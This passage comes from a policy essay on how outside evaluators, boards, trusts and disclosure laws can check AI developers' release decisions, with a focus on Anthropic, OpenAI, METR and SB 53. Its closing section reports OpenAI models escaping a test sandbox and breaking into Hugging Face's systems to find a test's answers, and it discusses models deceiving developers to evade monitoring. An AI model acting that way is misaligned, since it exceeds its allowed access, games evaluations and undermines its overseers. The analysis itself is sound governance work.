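A company can also narrow an assessment without ending it. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that early in December, Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo Research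 from reaching a definitive finding. Whoever is right, Apollo Research was free to complain in public less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, while an assessor bound to silence would have had to accept the narrower scope or leave.

### METR's first reports from Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a company's models speed up work on their successors, staff may have less time to notice a problem in one model before the next arrives. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

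METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the statement left out an uncertainty that would have made the risk look greater, and nobody without the private version could have known about the omission.

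METR also had a more important disagreement with Anthropic, over whether Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they had, but accepts that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

METR's own estimate was uncertain. Most of its team judged that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

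Because the benchmarks left many questions unanswered, the other evidence was very important, but the public saw little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

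The company's reason for redacting is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a rival had sped up its research. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or avoids embarrassment. METR can tell, and it may inform readers when a conclusion depends on hidden evidence. Readers then have to trust METR, so its independence matters more the more the company redacts.

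### METR's independence from Anthropic

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The essay, published in September between Amodei's commitment and the October announcement, makes three main objections.

The first concerns personal and financial ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The tokens METR accepts are worth money. METR also received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organization. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the programme. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

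METR can answer some of these concerns. It relies on donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The RAND grant, if included in that sum, is only about a seventh of it. But the social ties remain, and people can go easy on friends even without a financial motive.

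The November reports are better evidence than a policy, because METR publicly disputed Anthropic's judgement about its own threshold. But the disagreement was mild, and METR accepted the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic, that the risk was low. The reports do not show what either side would do about a finding that could stop a release.

Cotra suggests that evaluators publish their evidence and methods as another safeguard. Other scientists could then tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and a company would gain less by hiring the friendly one. Anthropic's redactions removed much of this safeguard in METR's first assessment.

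The second objection is METR's size. It had about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so it could not keep track of everything Anthropic does. Six people can still investigate one question well, as financial auditors do when they check a sample of transactions, but they cannot assure anyone that nothing is wrong elsewhere in the company.

Gyges's third objection is that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. The October terms protect METR's right to publish, and an expulsion would attract attention, which gives Anthropic a reason to avoid one. But a company with a sufficiently damaging secret might prefer bad publicity about an expulsion to publication of the secret.

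### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal agency, keeps resident examiners in the largest national banks. The law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot send them away. If they find an unsafe practice, the agency can order the bank to stop it, fine the bank, or remove the people responsible.

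METR has none of these powers. It can ask for information and publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can decline the request or ignore the conclusions. Gyges's criticism of the comparison is correct on this point.

METR, however, has an advantage over bank examiners because it publishes its findings, so customers, legislators and rival researchers can respond even if Anthropic does not. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, and a bank that discloses its own rating without permission breaks the rules. Depositors and investors must therefore trust that the regulator acts on what it learns.

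Legal powers do not guarantee tough oversight. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to lead a review of its own supervision. His 2009 report found that the bank's supervisors were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw. These supervisors were public employees with legal powers, so Gyges's worry about closeness would remain even if Congress gave METR's role to a government agency. Rotating staff regularly can reduce the problem. The conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors address the same concern.

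### Audits, the EU code and safe harbours

Illinois has gone further than any other US state towards requiring outside checks. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These developers will not be able to end all outside scrutiny because they dislike the results, but if they can choose and pay their auditors, they may prefer lenient ones. Some companies also release several models a year, so an auditor may report on a model that has already been replaced. Annual audits are better suited to matters that change more slowly, such as whether a company follows its own safety procedures.

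The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing by their own staff. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and did not find one. The first exception relies heavily on the developer's own judgement, which outside evaluators are supposed to check.

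Signatories also agree to give independent evaluators free access after release, and may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. This limits delay more firmly than a company's promise to negotiate with each assessor.

The AI Act, which backs the code, empowers the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These powers are closer to a bank examiner's than anything in METR's agreement with Anthropic is, although the Commission uses them for particular investigations and does not station staff inside companies.

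Researchers who use only the public interface do not have to ask for access, but the developer can take it away. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies' terms of use often prohibit the methods that safety researchers need, such as jailbreaks. Some companies have suspended researchers' accounts. The paper proposes two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect such researchers from losing their accounts, possibly by letting an independent body decide who qualifies.

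The second commitment matters because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit still needs an account to test a model. The US Copyright Office considered this problem in 2024, when researchers asked for an exemption from the ban on circumventing digital locks. It recommended against the exemption, reasoning that the obstacles came from the platforms' control over access and that an exemption would not remove them.

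Companies worry that people seeking dangerous information will pose as researchers. The EU code addresses this by having signatories agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators, provided that the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. This kind of safe harbour protects research on models that outsiders can already access, but it does not give anyone a right to see training records or internal deployments.

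## Boards and trusts with power over company decisions

METR can report that Anthropic has underestimated a risk, but it cannot make the company delay a release. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, so by law their boards direct the business and can order managers to delay or cancel a release. If the chief executive resists, the board can appoint a new one.

These powers help against decision capture only if the directors have less to gain from a release than the managers do. In most companies shareholders elect the directors, so directors who sacrifice profits risk losing their seats. At Anthropic and OpenAI, bodies with a public mission choose most or all of the directors.

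### Directors' duties in a public benefit corporation

Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must generally put shareholders first. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner.

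Anthropic's directors have more freedom than an ordinary board to delay a dangerous model. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An ordinary board could usually justify a delay by arguing that an accident would cost shareholders more, but Anthropic's board could justify one even if it left shareholders worse off.

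The duty is much less useful to someone who wants to force a reluctant board to delay. Delaware law protects directors' balancing decisions if the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgement would approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so people whom a model might harm cannot sue under it unless they own shares. In a listed company, those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, $2 million buys about 22,500 shares, so many investors qualify.

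### The duty to monitor critical risks

Directors of all Delaware companies have a duty to monitor. They must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholder lawsuits over breaches of this duty rarely got past the first stage until the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019.

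That case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Ice cream was the company's only product, so food safety was critical to it. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received reports of contamination for years. But the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The court allowed the case to proceed.

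In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The judge found that shareholders had adequately alleged that Boeing's board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and had ignored the warning from the first crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither case went to trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

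The alleged failure at Blue Bell resembles part of what went wrong before the Challenger launch, when the NASA officials with final authority never heard the engineers' objections. A board that arranges to see evaluation results and staff objections is less likely to miss such warnings. But directors who hear a warning, consider it in good faith and approve the release anyway have probably met the duty. Courts have also applied the duty mainly to breaches of the law and have been reluctant to penalize directors for taking ordinary business risks, so how far it covers AI dangers that no law addresses is uncertain.

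### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The law lets Anthropic's directors put safety before profit but gives them little reason to do so. The company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give them one by changing who elects them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares with no claim on profits. These shares gave it the power to elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

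*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the arrangement in the final prospectus for the share offering, which closed in November. Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, though one of those four seats requires additional approval. It can also remove the directors it elects. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

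Four trustees were serving at the time of the offering, and one seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist.

Trustees with no financial stake in a company can still have reasons to please it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced his work as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a similar job has a reason to stay on good terms with management, and a waiting period between the two roles would weaken that incentive.

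The trust cannot order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing explicitly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust would normally have to do this through the directors.

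### The founders' special share

The offering left Anthropic with five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
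| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills the three board seats that the trust does not. The founders' single Class F share carries a majority of that vote, and issuing more shares to the public does not dilute that majority. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that any four of the seven founders can direct the share. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

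This arrangement protects Anthropic from outside investors who might want faster profits. Amazon and Google, which together owned about 28% of the company after the offering, have no general vote. However, the founders also have a large financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $21 billion at the price on 20 November. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but each founder's remaining 20% would be worth about $4 billion. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are also Anthropic's chief executive and president, so the arrangement protects the company's managers as well as its mission.

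### Overruling or changing the trust

Anthropic had a way to override the trustees from the start. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a large enough majority of shareholders could dismiss the trust before the offering. They call this mechanism a "kill switch". Anthropic called it a failsafe and did not publish the full details. A contributor to the LessWrong forum, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the company's charter in early October and found no provision for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. Any mechanism for dissolving the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

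Anthropic's public offering changed the balance of power between its founders and its trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through their own class of shares, which Anthropic had planned as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

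Public investors have less than half of the votes, so they cannot win a general vote against the founders. As long as the founders support the trust, it is safer from an investor revolt than before. It is less secure in a dispute with the founders, who include the managers it is supposed to check. Employees could decide the outcome of such a dispute. Some may care more about safety than the founders do, but many own shares and would lose money if a delay hurt the company.

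### The path of an objection at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic's safety researchers conclude that a new model is too willing to help with cyberattacks, and they ask for a three-month delay. The chief executive decides to release it anyway because a competitor has just launched a similar model. The objection could go through the following steps.

1. The researchers cannot stop the release themselves. They need someone to take the objection to the board.
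2. The board can overrule the chief executive. If an ordinary decision needs four of the seven votes, the four directors elected by the trust can order the delay even if the other three oppose it. If one of the four disagrees, the objection needs support from a director the founders elected.
3. The trust can remove a director it elected who sides with the chief executive, and appoint another. This takes time, and the company may release the model first.
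4. The founders cannot remove the trust's directors through the general vote. With the employees' support, on Mowshowitz's reading, they can overrule the trust. The chief executive would need at least three other founders to agree, as well as the employees.
5. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. They could sue the directors, but a court would probably defer to an informed board whether it had chosen the release or the delay.

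A vacant board seat can change the result of a vote. When loops described the board in early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. The objection would have failed at the second step unless a director elected by shareholders had supported it.

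The first step also depends on someone telling the board. Before the offering, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. An ordinary product release is a different kind of action, so trustees might learn of an objection to a release only if managers, directors or staff chose to tell them.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

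The directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used a board's strongest power on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors had no vote, but Microsoft, the largest of them, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

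Sources disagree about how far Altman's dismissal was about safety. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission demanded it. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, found in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The two explanations overlap, because directors who cannot trust the chief executive's reports cannot judge whether a release is safe.

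The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without the staff. A board that delays one model is much less likely to provoke a mass resignation than one that dismisses a popular chief executive, so the episode is weaker evidence about the power to delay a release. It still shows that employees with a large financial stake can defeat directors who have none.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

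When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the company became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can block company actions related to safety and security.

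The attorneys general of Delaware and California could influence these terms because they enforce the law on charities, and the nonprofit's assets had to serve its charitable purpose. Their conditions for not opposing the restructuring included the following:

- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the interests of shareholders.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
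- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These conditions go further than Anthropic's charter, which requires directors to balance safety against shareholders' returns. An objection to a release could also take effect in fewer steps at OpenAI, because the committee could halt the release without persuading or replacing any of the company's directors. If the company's board resisted, the Foundation could replace its members. OpenAI's investors have no equivalent of the kill switch, and the attorneys general could take OpenAI to court for breaking its commitments.

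The committee may also have better information than Anthropic's trustees, because it will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. In May 2026 all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so a director in both roles who votes to halt a release is overruling a company they help to run. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board. Fried does not expect these directors to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks their successors could be much less friendly to management. He also suspects that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

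### The dispute over the trust's value

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, since shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. The trust now elects a majority of the board, and the offering documents describe its powers in much more detail, which answers part of this criticism. The criticism still applies to the founders if Mowshowitz is right that they and the employees can overrule the trust.

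Mowshowitz instead criticizes the trust for looking like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, though he expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The appointments support his view. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the first trustees, left in 2024. The directors elected by the trust include Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it emphasized his experience overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines.

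That experience is relevant because drug companies regularly decide whether a valuable product is safe enough to sell. A director can also take a warning seriously without being able to do the research behind it. But a board without specialists will find it harder to tell when managers have chosen a test likely to give reassuring results, and it will depend more on outside evaluators.

Fried and Reiter worry that bodies like the trust may do too much as well as too little. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board whose members chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced it would not renew the licence of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold Unilever securities.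 In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the board had wanted.

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors made a similar mistake in 2023, since Altman stayed and many of the people most concerned about safety left. They know of only three companies where people can override investors in favor of a mission so sharply opposed to investors' interests, and Anthropic is the third. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

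Three cases are too few to support a general rule, and Ben & Jerry's is a poor match for Anthropic. Unilever kept control of the subsidiary's finances and operations, which helped it bypass the independent board. Anthropic has no parent company, and the trust elects most of its directors. A three-month delay would also be easier to reverse than a public boycott or the dismissal of a chief executive.

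Fried defends the kill switch because it gives trustees a reason not to go too far. He expects them to back off if investors strongly dislike a plan. This protects investors but weakens the trust as a remedy for decision capture. Investors are most likely to object when a delay is very expensive, which is also when managers face the most commercial pressure to release. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the switch makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

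They also point out that such a body can restrain only its own company. If Anthropic's board delays a model, a competitor without a similar body may rush to take the business. The board might therefore reasonably decide that a delay would do little for public safety, and outsiders would find it difficult to distinguish that judgement from decision capture.

The designers' case for the trust is strongest when the trust is compared with an ordinary board. Anthropic's founders would otherwise choose every director through their special share, whereas the trust has people with no financial stake in a release choose four of them. Those directors may still approve a dangerous model, but they do not risk losing their seats to shareholders if they refuse.

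### Effects on safety decisions so far

There seems to be no public record of the trust changing a safety decision. Anthropic says the trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions, particularly those involving AI's risks, but the trust's clearest public actions have been appointments. Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that Anthropic's structure had not yet been tested.

This is only weak evidence that the trust has no influence. Boards and trustees usually give their advice in private, and managers may abandon a plan because they expect directors to reject it. But a trust that approved everything would leave the same public record. Anthropic could make it easier to tell whether the trust has influence by publishing, after a delay, how often trustees or directors objected to a release and what happened next.

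OpenAI's committee is also not publicly known to have halted a release. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee could delay releases and had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. The committee had this power when OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI updates its models often, and part-time directors cannot examine every change. To stop that update, they would have needed to hear about the testers' doubts before the launch.

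## Duties to disclose risks, incidents and decisions

If a company's leaders approve a release over the objections of safety staff, people outside the company may never find out. Disclosure duties can reveal the decision to regulators, who can fine the company, to courts, which can order it to change its practices, and to investors and customers, who can leave. Managers who expect these consequences have a reason to respect safety staff's findings.

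Disclosure duties work only if outsiders learn what the safety staff found, what the company decided and why. The reason for a decision can be the hardest of these to establish, as it was after the Challenger launch. Someone must also have the power and the will to act on the information.

### Safety frameworks and model reports under SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

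The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o would not have met this definition.

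| Disclosure | Audience | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | Public | By the time of release |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
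| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovering the danger |

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages severe risks. Under SB 53, it must describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer applies, and how the developer reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards but must then comply with what it has published, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. This also gives the developer a reason to write vaguely, because it is harder to violate a vague commitment.

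The report on a new model must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law does not require the developer to name the person who approved the release, mention staff objections, or discuss commercial pressure.

Developers may redact these public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator, though not an ordinary reader, could later recover a redacted passage.

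SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. The ban extends beyond formal reports, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Large developers that break these rules face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, and far less for the biggest. The fine alone would rarely exceed the profit from a major release, so the law depends heavily on the damage that publicity or a lawsuit could do.

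### The narrow definition of an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

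Only the last of these can cover a near miss. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers and steals data may injure no one and cause far less than $1 billion of damage.

The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report an incident long after it happens without breaking the rule. Incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use are also exempt from California's public records law, because the legislature thought they might contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report, but its information will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers won't learn which company was responsible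 for an incident.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government checks their claims. The report acknowledges that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, now works at Anthropic.

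### Reporting in New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Faster reports help officials respond to incidents, but they do not reveal overridden findings that have caused no incident.

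The EU asks for more information about the decision itself. Under its code of practice, developers of models with systemic risk send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release, and the public gets at most a summary. In the report, developers must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and how they decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

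The code also has a broader list of reportable incidents than SB 53. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is hurt. The deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission therefore has a stronger penalty as well as better information about the decision, but the public depends on it to use them.

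### Duties to investors

Developers that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, must also describe the material risks to their business, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. They do this when they first sell shares and update the description in annual and quarterly reports. They must disclose a material cybersecurity incident affecting their own systems within four business days of deciding that it is material.

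In an amended filing of 10 November for its share offering, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five developers, cites the filing. The warning describes the general danger to investors but does not disclose whether a particular model had exceeded a threshold.

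Securities law penalizes misleading statements more readily than silence. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX. After the first crash, Boeing publicly said the plane was safe, although the regulator alleged that it knew a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem. The charges covered Boeing's assurances to investors but not its decision to keep the plane flying. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges.

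A listed AI developer would face a similar risk if it overrode a safety finding and then told investors that its models had passed every test. If it said nothing about the finding, investors would have a much weaker case. A release that endangers the public may not endanger the share price, and could raise profits for years.

### A release above the company's own threshold

Suppose a developer's framework requires strong extra safeguards before the release of any model above a certain level of biological risk. The safety team rates a new model above that level and reports that the safeguards are not ready. The chief executive releases the model anyway to keep up with a competitor, and nobody has yet been harmed. The company is listed in the United States, has signed the EU code, and sells the model in California, New York and Europe.

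| Rules | What the company must disclose | Audience and timing | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A summary of the risk assessment, its result, and the steps taken under the framework | The public, by the time of release | The team's objection, who overruled it, and the competitor's influence |
| RAISE Act | Largely the same, once the act is in force | The public, by the time of release | Largely the same |
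| EU AI Act and code | Why the company considers the risk acceptable and how it decided to proceed | The AI Office, normally by the time of release | The team's own account, and most details from the public |
| Securities law | Material risks to the business | Investors, usually in the next quarterly or annual report | Any risk that is not material to investors |

If the company's report under SB 53 is honest, anyone can compare it with the framework and see that the company broke its own rule. The Attorney General could then sue and win a penalty without proving the company's commercial motive, which would still be unknown.

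The chief executive could avoid this outcome by having the company commission a second assessment that rates the model below the threshold, and publish that as its result. If the second assessment was reasonable and made in good faith, the public might never hear of the first. The company could also weaken its framework just before the release. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the model could be in use for most of that time.

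The company could also lie, which would violate SB 53, but outsiders would probably need an employee, a subpoena or an evaluator with inside access to find out. The incident rules would not help, because there would be no incident to report.

### OpenAI's disclosures after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

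SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. It is less clear that the exclusion applies, because it covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. If the models had deceived OpenAI to avoid its monitoring, and this had materially increased catastrophic risk, the company might have had to report it to the state, but not to the public.

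OpenAI released the details slowly. It published a preliminary account on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) and added seven bullet points a week later. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the bullet points with the much fuller report that Hugging Face had released. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Some delay was reasonable, because the investigation was continuing and details of an unrepaired software flaw could have helped other attackers.

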